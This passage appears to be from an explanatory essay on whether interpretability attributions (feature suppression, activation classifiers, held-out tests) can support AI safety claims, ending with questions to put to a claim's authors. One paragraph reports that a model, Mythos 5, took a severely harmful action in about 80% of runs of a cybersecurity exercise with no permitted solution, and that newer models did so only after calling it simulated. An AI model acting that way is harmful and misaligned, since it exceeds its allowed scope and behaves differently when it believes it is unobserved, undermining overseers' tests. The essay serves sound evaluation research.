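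Joshi and colleagues reply that such success may not carry over to other conditions. For example, edits to a model's factual knowledge can fail when someone rephrases the question, and classifiers trained on activations can lose accuracy on new kinds of text. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a practical task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would succeed on the task but fail elsewhere. *Dead Salmons* is also pragmatic but points out that a practical benchmark without a null model or a measure of uncertainty can produce false discoveries too.

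As the pragmatic view holds, the best way to show that suppressing a feature removes a behaviour in a customer-service model is to suppress it and try many new customer requests. Any backup mechanism that matters for those requests will have a chance to act, so the developer doesn't need to know how many circuits there are. Even an effect that is perfectly identified on one set of prompts can differ on another. The analysis does show which assumption to check, such as whether a second pathway becomes active on other prompts.

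Held-out cases usually come from the same source as the cases used to develop the method, but safety claims often concern unusual situations. Anthropic's testing before release didn't indicate that Mythos 5 would misbehave as severely as it did. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. When it later built such an exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious even about that improvement, because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the exercise was simulated.

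Prediction and control are enough to support a claim about cases like those tested. General claims about removal or monitoring also need held-out cases in which a different mechanism might take over. For a claim that nothing in the model produces a behaviour, held-out success can only lower the upper bound on how often that behaviour occurs in similar cases.

### Questions to ask

Someone who has to rely on a safety claim based on an attribution can ask its authors:

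- Does the claim concern influence, removal, monitoring or absence, and is the evidence of the matching kind?
- What did you change, what did you put in its place, and could the rest of the model respond?
- Did you look for backups after suppressing the main component, and how large were the sets you tested?
- If you found nothing, has the same method found a mechanism that you knew was there, including one with a backup?
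- Would a randomised or partly trained network have given the same result?
- Which inputs did you test, and which situations that matter did you leave out?
- What result would make you withdraw the claim?
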